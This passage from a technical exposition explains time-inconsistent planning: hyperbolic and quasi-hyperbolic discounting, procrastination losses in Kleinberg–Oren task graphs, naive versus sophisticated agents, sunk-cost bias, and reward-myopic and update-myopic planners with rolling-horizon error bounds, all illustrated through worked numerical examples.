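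Even when an equilibrium exists, a programmer needs a way to find it. The obvious method is policy iteration, which involves guessing a policy for the later selves, computing the present self's best response, using that as the next guess, and repeating. In the task example, this never settles without the bonus, because "always do it" leads to "never do it", which leads back to "always do it". Cao and Wang prove that with the bonus, if the agent discounts the future strongly enough, the equilibrium is unique and the method converges exponentially fast. They also construct a two-state problem with weak discounting in which policy iteration alternates between two policies, although there may be only one equilibrium.

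Under their error bound, a smaller λ brings the computed policy closer to an equilibrium of the original game, but it also weakens the guarantee that the iterations converge, because the convergence rate depends on 1/λ. Computing what a sophisticated agent does is therefore still not routine when the agent is patient and the problem is long.

### Hyperbolic discounting in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from the rewards it receives, normally assumes exponential discounting. Fedus and colleagues (2019) brought hyperbolic discounting into deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) argue that this work overlooked the need for policies that depend on time, a criticism they credit to Schultheis and colleagues (2022).

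The objection follows from the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent with k = 1 wants the best plan by the weights it has at step 0, and it faces a fork that offers 1 immediately or 1.5 a step later. If it reaches the fork at step 0, the options are worth 1 and 0.75, so it should take the 1. If it reaches the fork at step 9, they are worth 0.1 and 0.136, so it should wait. A stationary policy assigns one action to each state regardless of the time, so it must be wrong in one of these cases.

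Moghimi and colleagues index the policy by time and solve problems with a known final step by backward induction. For problems without a known final step, they follow the chosen discount function up to a planning horizon, then switch to a policy based on ordinary exponential discounting, and they bound the loss from switching. Their method earned higher returns than Fedus and colleagues' method in a simple environment, and they also report gains on Atari video games.

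They also show that the effect of a discount function depends on the agent's attitude to risk. In a small grid with six possible targets, replacing exponential discounting (a factor of 0.8 per step) with hyperbolic discounting made a risk-neutral agent switch from the second-nearest target to the nearest. The same change made two risk-averse agents switch to more distant targets with higher worst-case payoffs.

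The criticism is right about an agent that should carry out its original plan. Moghimi and colleagues call such an agent time-consistent, but it is consistent only because it never reconsiders the plan with fresh weights. Cao and Wang point out that reinforcement learning with hyperbolic discounting has mostly computed such policies, which they call precommitment policies, and that later selves may not want to follow them. Fred planned to quit, but he does not follow a precommitment policy, because each morning he starts again from d = 0.

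If Fred is modeled as a naive agent, the future choices he imagines must depend on the delay, since he evaluates a fork nine steps ahead differently from one directly in front of him. In a problem without a deadline, his actual choices depend only on the state, because the delay is zero every time he acts. A program that learned the time-indexed policy and followed it step by step would therefore wrongly predict that Fred quits on schedule.

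## Working out what naive replanning costs

When a naive agent keeps putting off a task, its losses may be almost nothing or many times the effort of doing the task at the start. In 1991 the economist George Akerlof used his own delay in shipping a package to explain how small misjudgments add up. Shipping it was a chore, but each day he waited was another day nobody could use the contents. Every day he resolved to send it the next day. It left months later, when a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment.

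Suppose sending the package takes an effort of f, and each day of delay causes a loss of x. If the agent multiplies immediate effort by b, waiting a day seems to save (b − 1)f but adds a loss of x, so a naive agent waits whenever (b − 1)f is greater than x. With f = 10, x = 1 and b = 1.2, the perceived total is 12 for sending the package today and 11 for sending it tomorrow. The comparison is the same every morning because past losses add equally to both options. The agent loses only 1 with each day's mistake, but after 30 days it has lost 30, three times the effort it was avoiding.

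### The task graph

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) turned Akerlof's argument into a general model. It represents a task as a directed acyclic graph in which each node is a stage of progress and each edge is an action with a cost. The agent starts at node s and has to reach the goal, t. At each node, it multiplies the cost of the next edge by b, adds the true costs of the edges after it, and picks the route with the lowest total. It takes one step along that route, then recalculates. The agent is a naive quasi-hyperbolic discounter with b = 1/β and δ = 1.

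In their small example, b is 2. One edge from s costs 16 and leads to A, and two edges of cost 2 then lead through B to the goal. Another edge from s costs 8 and leads to C, where the route forks. From C, it costs 8 to reach D and another 8 to reach the goal, or 2 to reach E and another 16 to reach the goal.

| Agent's position | Route | Perceived cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | A, B, t | 2×16 + 2 + 2 = 36 | 20 |
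| s | C, D, t | 2×8 + 8 + 8 = 32 | 24 |
| s | C, E, t | 2×8 + 2 + 16 = 34 | 26 |
| C | D, t | 2×8 + 8 = 24 | 16 |
| C | E, t | 2×2 + 16 = 20 | 18 |

The agent sets off for C, intending to go on through D. At C, the edge to D comes next, so the agent doubles that edge's cost and turns to E instead. Its route costs 8 + 2 + 16 = 26, while the cheapest route costs 20. Kleinberg and Oren call the agent's true cost divided by the minimum the cost ratio, which is 1.3 here. A sophisticated agent takes the same route in this graph. It knows at s that it would turn to E, but it still prefers C because it evaluates the route through C at 34 and the route through A at 36.

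### How the loss becomes exponential

The loss in Akerlof's example grows by the same amount each day. It grows much faster if the task's cost rises each day. Suppose the task costs c^i on day i and waiting is free. On day i, a naive agent compares b × c^i for acting now with c^(i+1) for acting tomorrow, so it waits whenever c is less than b. With b = 2 and c = 1.5, it compares 2 with 1.5 on day 0, then 3 with 2.25 on day 1. The ratio is the same every day, so the agent waits until the deadline. If the deadline is day 10, its cost is 1.5^10, about 58 times the minimum.

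A sophisticated agent with the same b reasons backward from the deadline on day 10, when it has to act. On day 9 it would wait, because acting the next day costs only 1.5 times as much. Waiting on day 8 would therefore mean acting on day 10, at 2.25 times the cost of day 8. This is above the threshold of 2, so it would act on day 8. By the same reasoning, it would wait on every odd day and act on every even day, so it acts on day 0 and incurs the minimum cost. If the deadline were day 11, it would act on odd days instead, so it would wait until day 1 and incur 1.5 times the minimum cost.

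The chain is shaped like a fan, with a path of waiting days and an edge from each day to the goal. Kleinberg and Oren prove that exponential loss requires a large fan. For any λ above 1, if a sufficiently large graph with n nodes has a cost ratio above λ^n, it contains a fan whose path has at least a fixed fraction of n nodes. Here, a graph "contains" a fan if merging connected groups of nodes and discarding the rest can produce the fan, ignoring edge directions.

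The proof relies on the agent never taking a step that raises the lowest remaining cost by more than a factor of b, because it would see that such a step was bad. To reach a node where the remaining cost is exponentially high, the agent must therefore pass through many levels of remaining cost. The proof uses the last node the agent visits at each level. The lowest-cost path from that node to the goal cannot pass through later nodes on the agent's route, which have higher remaining costs, or return to earlier ones, because the graph has no cycles. These separate paths to the goal are the ribs of the fan.

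A fan does not guarantee a large loss. With c = 2.5 and b = 2, the graph has the same shape, but the naive agent does the task on day 0. Akerlof's package also gives a fan, but the loss grows only in proportion to the delay.

### What foresight guarantees

Sophisticated agents never incur exponential losses of this kind. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove that their cost ratio is at most b in a task graph of any size. The proof works backwards from the goal, assuming at each node that the bound holds from every later node. The agent can take the first edge of the lowest-cost route, after which its later selves will incur at most b times the minimum remaining cost. The agent also multiplies the cost of that first edge by b, so the perceived cost of this option is at most b times the cost of the lowest-cost route. The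 agent chooses the option with the lowest perceived cost, and the true cost of that option is no higher than its perceived cost, so the bound holds at this node too. For a naive agent, the true cost can exceed the perceived cost, because the perceived cost relies on a wrong prediction of the costs its later selves will incur.

The bound cannot be lower than b. If a task costs 1 today and 1.99 tomorrow, an agent with b = 2 waits, whether or not it foresees its own behaviour.

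In some graphs the naive agent does better than the sophisticated one. Suppose that b is 2 and that a job takes 10 units of work now, followed by a finishing step that costs 1 if done promptly or 1.9 if postponed. The agent can also put off the whole job, at a later cost of 21.8. The naive agent expects to finish promptly, so it perceives the cost of starting as 21. It starts, then postpones the last step, for a total cost of 11.9. The sophisticated agent knows that it would postpone the last step, so it perceives the cost of starting as 21.9. It puts off the whole job, at a cost of 21.8. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the sophisticated agent's cost can come arbitrarily close to b times the naive agent's but never exceeds that.

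Partially naive agents know of their bias but misjudge its size, and how much they can lose depends on the direction of the error. Let b′ be the agent's belief about its future b. If the agent is too pessimistic (b′ > b), its cost ratio is at most b′. If it is even slightly too optimistic (b′ < b), its loss can be exponential, as it is for a fully naive agent. In the chain with b = 2 and c = 1.5, an agent with b′ = 1.4 expects to act tomorrow, so it waits every day and incurs 58 times the minimum cost. An agent with b′ = 1.6 expects tomorrow's self to wait too, so it acts on day 0. But if the cost grows by a factor of 1.8 a day, the same agent expects to act tomorrow and ends up incurring 357 times the minimum. Any growth factor between b′ and b causes this delay, so a damaging chain exists for every degree of optimism, though it may have to be long.

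For rewards, the ranking reverses and the naive agent does better, as with the cinema coupon. Suppose the agent can collect a reward once, on any day i from 0 to 10, and the reward is worth 1.5^i. With b = 2, the naive agent waits until day 9 and collects about 38, when the maximum is about 58. The sophisticated agent knows that it would give in on day 9, so it would give in on day 8 too, and the same reasoning leads back to day 0, when it takes 1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the best possible reward, while a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small share.

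The sophisticated agent can avoid collecting early by giving up one option. If it cannot collect on day 9, then on day 8 it waits, because 1.5^10 is larger than 2 × 1.5^8. Each earlier self then waits as well, and the agent collects the full 58. Kleinberg and colleagues generalise this to any graph with more than b nodes. For any k above 2, deleting a suitable set of at most 2/k of the edges ensures that the agent collects at least 1/n^k of the original optimum. This guarantee is still weak, but the shortfall is no longer exponential.

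### Giving up halfway

The agents in the chains of rising costs had to finish, but Kleinberg and Oren also let the agent quit. They put a reward at the goal, and the agent stops at any node where every route to the goal seems to cost more than the reward is worth. The reward always lies in the future, so the agent never multiplies it by b.

Suppose a task has a reward of 7 and two steps that cost 1 and then 4, with b = 2. At the start, the task seems to cost 2 + 4 = 6, which is less than the reward, so a naive agent takes the first step. The second step then seems to cost 8, which is more than the reward, so the agent quits, having incurred a cost of 1 and received no reward. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would quit, so it never starts.

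The option of quitting limits the total cost in long chains. The agent takes a step only if b times its cost is at most the reward, so no step it takes costs more than the reward divided by b, and the total grows at most linearly with the number of steps. If finishing the task with rising costs brings a reward of 10, the naive agent with b = 2 quits on day 5, when even acting tomorrow would cost 11.4. It has incurred no cost, but it has missed a net gain of 9.

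A deadline can prevent this kind of failure. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student on a three-week course who must complete two projects for a reward of 16. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both, and her b is 2. In the first week she does nothing and plans one project for each of the other two. In the second week, doing one project now and one later looks like 8 + 4 = 12, while doing both in the last week looks like 2 + 9 = 11, so she waits again. In the last week the two projects look like 18, which is more than the reward, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, which removes a single node from the graph, she does one project that week and one the next, and gets the reward for a total effort of 9.

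Deleting every route except the best one can keep a naive agent from finishing. Suppose b is 2 and the reward for learning the violin is 20. The first lessons cost 4. After them, the ambitious course costs 10 and then 1, and the relaxed one costs 5 and then 9. At the start, the ambitious course appears to cost 8 + 10 + 1 = 19, so the agent begins. After the first lessons it appears to cost 21, more than the reward, but the relaxed course appears to cost 19, so the agent switches to that and finishes. Without the ambitious course, the whole task would have appeared to cost 22, and the agent would never have begun. Kleinberg and Oren use learning the violin to interpret a graph of this kind, and note that such a design may be deceptive or may be good for the learner.

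This makes the designer's problem hard. Halpern and Saraf (2023), in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, report a proof by Tang and colleagues that finding a set of options that gets a naive agent to the goal is NP-hard, so no fast method works in all cases unless P = NP. For a sophisticated agent, a single route is always enough, and Kleinberg and colleagues give a fast way to find one. But raising the reward can stop such an agent from starting. Suppose b is 2 and a task has two steps. The first costs 3, and the second costs 3 if done promptly or 5 if postponed. With a reward of 9, the agent knows it would never do the postponed step, because the cost would then look like 10, so it starts and finishes promptly. With a reward of 10, it knows it would postpone the second step and then do it. The whole task now looks like it costs 6 + 5 = 11, so the agent doesn't start.

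A designer may also want the agent to take a particular step. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) give the example of an engineer with b = 2 and a reward of 36, whose team leader wants a thorough evaluation. The thorough route has three steps of cost 10, for a perceived cost of 40, and the engineer prefers a shortcut with a perceived cost of 32. If the leader removes the shortcut, he chooses another easy route, with steps of 10, 8 and 8 and a perceived cost of 36. She then adds a link of cost 1 from the first stage of that route to the thorough one. When he reaches that stage, the perceived cost is 2 + 10 + 10 = 22 for switching and 24 for continuing, so he switches and completes the evaluation. Belova and colleagues prove that finding the fewest such changes is NP-hard, even for graphs that are close to being trees.

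Splitting a task is often simpler than removing options. Halpern and Saraf let a designer divide an edge into smaller steps, and the agent can still switch to any of its earlier alternatives after each step. For an edge on the lowest-cost route, the best two-way split puts (b − 1)/(2b − 1) of the work in the first step. With b = 2 that is one third, and the agent acts as if b were 4/3 for that task. In the chain with c = 1.5, doing the first third on day 0 appears to cost 2/3 + 2/3, or 1.33, and the remaining two thirds then also appear to cost 1.33. Both are less than the 1.5 the agent expects waiting to cost, so it finishes at once, at a total cost of 1 instead of 58. The model assumes that pausing between steps has no cost and that the agent sees the second step as future work, which may not be true if both steps fall in the same afternoon.

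Kleinberg and Oren calculate how splitting a task into steps affects how many agents complete it, in a population whose values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the task takes effort worth half its reward, 50 per cent of the agents complete it undivided, 71 per cent complete it under the best split into two steps, and 84 per cent under the best split into four. Every agent who takes the first step finishes the task.

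### Adding sunk-cost bias

People are often reluctant to give up something they have already spent money or effort on. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) adds this sunk-cost bias to the task graph by making the agent feel a loss of λ times its past spending if it quits.

In their first example, a yoga class brings a reward of 19. A basic gym membership costs 1, after which the class costs 12 in effort and fees. A deluxe membership costs 4, after which the class costs 10. With b = 2 and λ = 1/2, an agent that is naive about both biases buys the basic membership and then skips the class, because going feels like a loss of 5 and quitting like a loss of 0.5. An agent that foresees both biases buys the deluxe membership, because it knows that going will then feel like a loss of 1 and quitting like a loss of 2. It goes to the class and ends up with 5, one less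 than an unbiased agent. A sophisticated agent without sunk-cost bias buys neither membership.

Their second example shows the opposite effect. A four-week class requires three projects and brings a reward of 17.5. A week with one project costs 4, a week with two costs 10, and an idle week is free. With b = 2, a sophisticated agent without sunk-cost bias knows that it would quit if it had two projects left in the last week, so it does one in each of the last three weeks and gains 5.5. An agent with λ = 3/4 would not quit at that point, because it would already have spent 4 on the first project. It foresees that after the first project it would leave the other two to the last week and do them both. When it is about to do the first project, that project's cost counts double, so the class seems to cost 8 + 10 = 18, which is more than the reward, and the agent never starts.

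Sunk-cost bias also removes the protection that quitting gives a naive agent. Each cost the agent incurs makes quitting feel worse, which has the same effect as multiplying the reward by up to 1 + λ/b at each step. Kleinberg and colleagues construct graphs in which an agent that is naive about both its present bias and its sunk-cost bias incurs a total cost exponentially larger than the reward. An agent that foresees only its present bias can still suffer exponential losses. If it foresees both biases, its payoff is lower than an unbiased agent's by at most (b − 1) times the minimum cost.

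### Typical losses

Loss can grow exponentially only if delay repeatedly makes the rest of the task harder. *Present-Biased Optimization* (Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach, 2021) studies tasks in which this cannot happen because the agent assembles a set of items and keeps whatever it has chosen. Suppose a reader wants to learn about 30 topics and can read either a booklet on one topic, which takes an hour, or a thick book on all the remaining topics, which takes three. With b = 2, the reader counts immediate hours double, so starting a thick book seems to take 6 hours, while a booklet now and a thick book later seems to take 2 + 3 = 5. The reader makes the same choice each time and spends 30 hours on 30 booklets instead of three hours on one thick book, for a cost ratio of 10.

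Fomin and colleagues prove that the ratio in such tasks is at most the number of steps, because no item the agent picks costs more than the best complete solution. If the agent may choose only items that appeared in all its earlier plans, the ratio is at most b. The reader's first plan was one booklet and one thick book, so under this rule the total is 4 hours.

*Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) shows that the number of steps also limits the ratio in any task graph where the remaining cost never exceeds the original cost. Marathon training may meet this condition, since a runner who skips sessions loses fitness but does not fall below her starting level.

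A bias that varies from day to day also changes the result. Gravin and colleagues describe a student whose homework takes twice as much effort with each day of delay, and whose b each day is 1 with probability 1/3 and 3 otherwise. With ten possible delays, a constant b of 3 would make the student spend 1,024 times the minimum effort. With the varying b, the average is about 35 times the minimum, but the student has a 56 per cent chance of finishing by the second day with at most twice the minimum. If the effort grows by a factor of 1.5 a day instead, the average is only 4.3 times the minimum, although this student's average b is higher than the constant b of 2 that produced the factor of 58.

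The worst case over all graphs then depends on how often the bias is strong. Gravin and colleagues multiply each value b by the probability that the day's bias exceeds b, and take the largest product. If this product is below 1, the average cost ratio stays below a constant however long the task lasts. For example, if the bias is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, with values below 1 raised to 1, the ratio is at most 2.03. If the product is above 1, some graphs still produce exponential loss. A bias spread evenly between 1 and 3 gives 1.125, so in the worst graphs the ratio grows by about an eighth per day.

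Even with a fixed bias, the predicted loss may depend on how the agent chooses between options that look equally good. *Inconsistent Planning* (Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev, 2021) lets the agent choose at random when the options look exactly equal. In its example, writing reviews takes 6 hours, each day of delay wastes 3, and b is 2, so immediate effort counts double. On Monday, writing looks like 12 hours, and so does waiting, with 6 for the wasted time and 6 for writing later. The tie recurs daily until Friday's deadline. An agent that always waits spends 18 hours, one that always writes spends 6, and one that tosses a fair coin spends 8.8 on average. In some graphs, the tie-breaking rule alone changes the total exponentially. Dementiev and colleagues give a fast way to compute the mean and variance of the total, but show that computing the probability of staying within a given limit is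 intractable in general. Softmax noise would have a similar effect on near-ties, which are likely to be more common than exact ones.

These theorems don't show how much present bias harms people in practice. A worst-case ratio describes the most damaging graph for a given agent but doesn't measure how often people face such a graph. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open even how sophisticated and partially naive agents perform on average on random graphs, and an answer would apply to people only if those graphs resembled real tasks. The agent in the 58-fold chain also doesn't learn from breaking its plan nine days in a row, whereas a person might notice after three or four.

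## Limiting how far ahead the agent plans or expects to learn

A naive hyperbolic discounter considers every remaining step of a task but goes wrong because it misjudges how it will weigh those steps later. Evans and colleagues describe two agents that can go wrong because they ignore part of the future to save computing time. A reward-myopic agent plans as if the problem ended a few steps ahead. An update-myopic agent counts every future reward but assumes it will soon stop learning from what it observes.

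### The reward-myopic agent

At each step, the reward-myopic agent plans as if the problem will end after C_g more steps. It finds the best plan, takes the first action, discards the rest and plans again from its new state. If C_g is 5, it chooses its first action to maximise the total reward over steps 0 to 4 and its second to maximise the total over steps 1 to 5, even if the real problem lasts 1,000 steps.

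The textbook leaves the equation as an exercise. One solution adds a stopping rule to the recursion with a delay:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)] if d < C_g

EU(s, a, d) = 0 if d ≥ C_g

The next action a′ comes from C(s′, d + 1), as it does for the naive hyperbolic discounter, and d returns to 0 whenever the agent acts. The agent therefore gives full weight to the next C_g rewards, starting with the immediate one, and ignores the rest. With C_g = 1, it considers only the immediate reward.

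Suppose a task has three steps with a reward of -1 each and a fourth with a reward of 10, and doing nothing has a reward of 0. An agent with C_g = 3 counts only the first three steps, so it values starting at -3 and does nothing. It faces the same choice at every later time, so it never starts. An agent with C_g = 4 also counts the final reward, so it values starting at 7, and the value of continuing rises after each of the first three steps. If someone carried the first agent through the first step, it would count the two remaining negative rewards and the final reward, and would finish without further help.

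A cutoff can make an agent ignore losses as well as rewards. An agent with C_g = 4 takes an option that yields 2 now and loses 10 four steps later, because it counts only the gain of 2.

To illustrate the failure to start, Evans and colleagues use the analogy of climbing a mountain, which gets more exhausting until the summit. One remedy they mention is to give the agent artificial short-term rewards that stand in for long-term value. In the example, a credit of slightly more than 3 for completing the third step would get the agent with C_g = 3 to start.

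### Revising plans in the opposite direction

The cutoff amounts to a discount function with D(d) = 1 for delays below C_g and D(d) = 0 from C_g onwards. A plan is safe from revision only if the ratio D(d + 1)/D(d) is the same at every delay. Here the ratio is 1 until the last step before the cutoff, where it drops to 0, so the agent is time-inconsistent unless C_g is 1. In that case the weights are 1, 0, 0 and so on, which is exponential discounting with δ = 0, and the agent makes no plans that it could later contradict.

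The inconsistency comes from the moving cutoff, since Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a fixed end date sticks to its plans. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that an exponential discounter also has a kind of horizon, because nearby rewards make up most of its total. That horizon doesn't make the agent inconsistent, but it can still lead to bad decisions, because for any horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

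The ratio D(d + 1)/D(d) rises with the delay d for a hyperbola and falls for a cutoff, so the hyperbolic and cutoff agents can revise the same plan in opposite directions. Suppose two paths fork at time 2, and one gives a reward of 5 at time 3 while the other gives a reward of 9 at time 5. The table shows the value each agent assigns to the 5, then to the 9.

| Time | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Reward-myopic, C_g = 4 |
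|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 / 1.50 | 5 / 0 |
| 1 | 1.67 / 1.80 | 5 / 0 |
| 2 | 2.50 / 2.25 | 5 / 9 |

The hyperbolic agent plans to take the 9 but ends up taking the 5, because the 5 is nearer and its discounted value grows faster as both rewards approach. The reward-myopic agent plans to take the 5 because the 9 is still beyond its horizon, then switches to the 9 once it comes within range. If both were offered a free and binding choice at time 0, the hyperbolic agent would commit to the 9 and the reward-myopic agent to the 5.

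This contrast depends on the parameters. A hyperbolic agent with k below 2/3 still prefers the 9 at the fork, so it never changes its plan. A reward-myopic agent shows the reversal only when C_g is 4 or 5. With C_g of 6 or more, it sees both rewards from the start and sticks to the 9. With C_g of 2 or 3, it still can't see the 9 at the fork, so it takes the 5. With C_g = 1, it sees neither reward at the fork and picks at random.

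The contrast can also fail when a path has more than one reward. Suppose the first path gives a reward of 4 at time 3 and another of 10 at time 6, and the second gives a reward of 7 at time 4. With C_g = 5, the agent compares 4 with 7 at time 0 and plans to take the second path. At the fork, it compares 14 with 7 and takes the first. An observer who recorded only the first reward on each path would see the agent abandon a larger, later reward for a smaller, earlier one, as a hyperbolic discounter does.

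### What the cutoff saves

A hyperbolic discounter still has to compute remote rewards, even though it gives them little weight. A cutoff on how far ahead the agent plans avoids that computation. For example, the textbook's agent on a line has three possible moves. If it will act 1,000 times, a plain recursion must follow 3^1000 paths before the first step. With a cutoff of C_g = 5, it follows 3^5 = 243 paths at each step, or 243,000 in all.

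Memoization narrows the gap between full and short-horizon planning. With it, planning the whole problem covers a million combinations of position and time, while the 1,000 short plans cover 25 each, or 25,000 in total. Short plans save more work when the agent must also track its beliefs, because different sequences of observations can lead to different beliefs. They may save none in a small world, where the work of full planning grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

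Operations researchers use the same procedure and call it rolling-horizon or receding-horizon planning. The planner solves the problem for the next few periods, carries out only the current period's decisions, observes what happens and solves again from the new state. *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* describes this as by far the most common planning procedure in practice. Siddig, Song and Khademi (2021), in *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming*, apply it to a power system with hydroelectric and thermal generation.

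### How much it can lose

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and R and that the agent's true objective discounts exponentially by δ per step. All rewards from step H onwards are worth at most Rδ^H/(1 − δ) today. An agent that looks H steps ahead and replans at every step loses at most this much compared with the best possible policy. Replanning cannot leave the agent with less than the total value it expected from the old plan, because looking one step further each time only adds rewards that the old plan left out, and none of these are negative.

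Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre (1990), in *Error bounds for rolling horizon policies in discrete-time Markov control processes*, showed that this bound shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows for a broad class of problems. But Chang (2022), in *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, points out that the guarantee weakens as the discount factor approaches 1. If R = 1 and the loss must stay below 1, the bound requires a horizon of 22 steps at δ = 0.9 and 459 at δ = 0.99. Siddig and colleagues use a bound of this type to choose a horizon for a given tolerance.

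Without discounting, the bound is infinite, and the task with three costs before its reward shows why. Any guarantee must therefore come from the structure of the problem. *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* proves one for processes in which the influence of the past gradually fades. If today's action hardly affects where the process will be in ten steps, a planner loses little by ignoring what happens from then on, so this fading limits the loss much as discounting does.

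Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, look for such features in problems where the planner has an accurate model. One is the "action variation", which measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. If it is zero, actions affect only immediate rewards, and C_g = 1 is optimal. The action variation reaches its maximum of 2 when two actions lead to entirely different states, as starting and not starting do in the example. A high value does not by itself mean that a short horizon will lead to worse decisions, because the states may be equally good.

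*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines an "effective planning window", W, as the smallest number of steps an agent can look ahead, ignoring all later rewards, and still act optimally. For the four-step task, W is 4. The paper proves that a learner can solve a problem with T steps and A actions from at most T²A^W samples, so each additional step of required lookahead multiplies this limit by A.

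An agent can plan fewer steps ahead if it has a rough estimate of the value of the states where its plan ends. The plain reward-myopic agent values them all at zero. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) bounds the loss for an agent that includes such an estimate in its planning. If the only errors are in that estimate and δ is 0.9, the loss is at most 18 times the largest error when the agent plans one step ahead, 2.9 times with five steps and 1.1 times with ten. Errors in the agent's model of the world add a separate term to the bound, which accumulates over the steps of the plan.

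### When a shorter horizon is better

If the agent's model is poor, looking further ahead can make its decisions worse, even with unlimited computing time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explain this as overfitting. An agent that estimates a model from a few observations and then plans far ahead may choose a complex policy that fits chance patterns in its data.

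They shorten the horizon mainly by lowering the discount factor used for planning, δ, below the factor used to judge the result, δ_eval. Holding the rewards fixed, they count the policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At δ = 0 only one policy qualifies, the one that takes the largest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). This set of policies never shrinks as δ rises, and when δ is close enough to 1 it includes at least A^(S−2) policies, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A short horizon therefore limits the agent to a small set of policies, much as a statistician fits a curve with few parameters when data are scarce.

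Their bound on the loss has two terms. If the agent has seen n outcomes of every action in every state and knows the rewards, then with probability at least 1 − p its loss is at most

R(δ_eval − δ)/((1 − δ_eval)(1 − δ)) + (2R/(1 − δ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/p)/(2n))

where R is the largest reward and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at δ. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness, and it falls to zero as δ rises to δ_eval. The second is the cost of trusting a bad model. It grows with δ and shrinks with more data, so the best horizon gets longer as the agent learns. The bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size. At δ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90R, when no policy could earn more than 100R.

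In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions to learn from. They judged the resulting policies at δ_eval = 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. However, these problems favour short horizons. Each action leads at random to one of five states, so no reward lies at the end of a long chain of costs.

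Another of their experiments used a hard cutoff, like that of the reward-myopic agent. The planning program, UCT, had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures before each move. It played RockSample, a benchmark whose episodes last hundreds of steps. UCT always earned the most reward when it planned to an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 and then to 100,000.

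Recent planners with learned models show the same pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) varied the horizon on four simulated control tasks while keeping the learned model fixed. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 8.8 to 85.8 per cent lower than at the usual 6, and planning took more than three times as long. Because the planner observes the real state at every step, its model has to be accurate 20 steps ahead only if it plans that far.

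Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derive a bound that accounts for the problem's structure and is tighter than Jiang and colleagues' when the estimated model is accurate enough. Their results suggest that short horizons may be especially useful when the agent cannot observe the full state. A person who plans only three steps ahead in an unfamiliar city may therefore be using her limited knowledge well.

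### The update-myopic agent

The update-myopic agent considers rewards over the whole problem, but it assumes that it will learn only from its next C_m observations and then act on the beliefs it has at that point until the end. It actually keeps learning after that. The assumption matters only when something is hidden from the agent, since otherwise it has nothing to learn.

Let b be the agent's belief about the state. The expected utility of an action is the usual recursion, with no discounting:

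EU(b, a, d) = E[U(s, a)] + E[EU(b′, a′, d + 1)]

After imagining action a and observation o, the agent forms the new belief b′ by the rule

b′(s′) ∝ I × Σ b(s)T(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over all states s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum carries the old belief forward through the known effects of the action. The factor I adjusts it for the observation. If d is below C_m, I is the probability of observing o in state s′ after action a, and the rule is ordinary Bayesian updating. If d is C_m or more, I is 1, and the observation changes nothing.

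In a grid of streets, for example, an imagined later self keeps track of where it is, because its position follows from its own steps, but it learns nothing more about which restaurants are good. With C_m = ∞, the agent is the optimal planner.

### A bandit with one uncertain arm

A small bandit problem shows the difference between the two kinds of myopia. One arm always pays 0.5. The other either always pays 1, with probability 0.3, or always pays 0, and a single try reveals which.

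With T trials left, an update-myopic agent with C_m = 1 compares two plans. Staying with the safe arm has an expected reward of 0.5T. If the agent tries the uncertain arm, it has a 0.3 probability of getting 1 on every trial. Otherwise, it gets nothing on the first trial, switches to the safe arm, and gets 0.5 on each remaining trial. The expected reward from trying the uncertain arm is therefore 0.3T + 0.7 × 0.5(T − 1), or 0.65T − 0.35. This is 0.95 with two trials left, compared with 1 for the safe arm, and 1.6 with three trials left, compared with 1.5. The agent therefore explores whenever at least three trials remain, as does the optimal planner, because a single observation reveals everything there is to learn about the uncertain arm.

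A reward-myopic agent does the same calculation with C_g in place of T whenever more than C_g trials remain. It explores only if C_g is at least 3. With C_g = 2, it stays with the safe arm even if there are 100 trials, earning 50 when exploration would have earned an average of 64.65. A failure to explore can therefore be evidence about C_g, although an observer might interpret it as dislike of the other arm.

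Random errors can make up for a short horizon. An agent with C_g = 1 expects a reward of 0.3 from the uncertain arm and 0.5 from the other. With softmax noise at α = 10, it picks the uncertain arm 12 per cent of the time. On average it first tries that arm on about the eighth trial, and from then on it picks the better arm more than 99 per cent of the time. Over 100 trials it earns about 63, nearly as much as the optimal planner. At α = 1,000 it would almost never try the uncertain arm.

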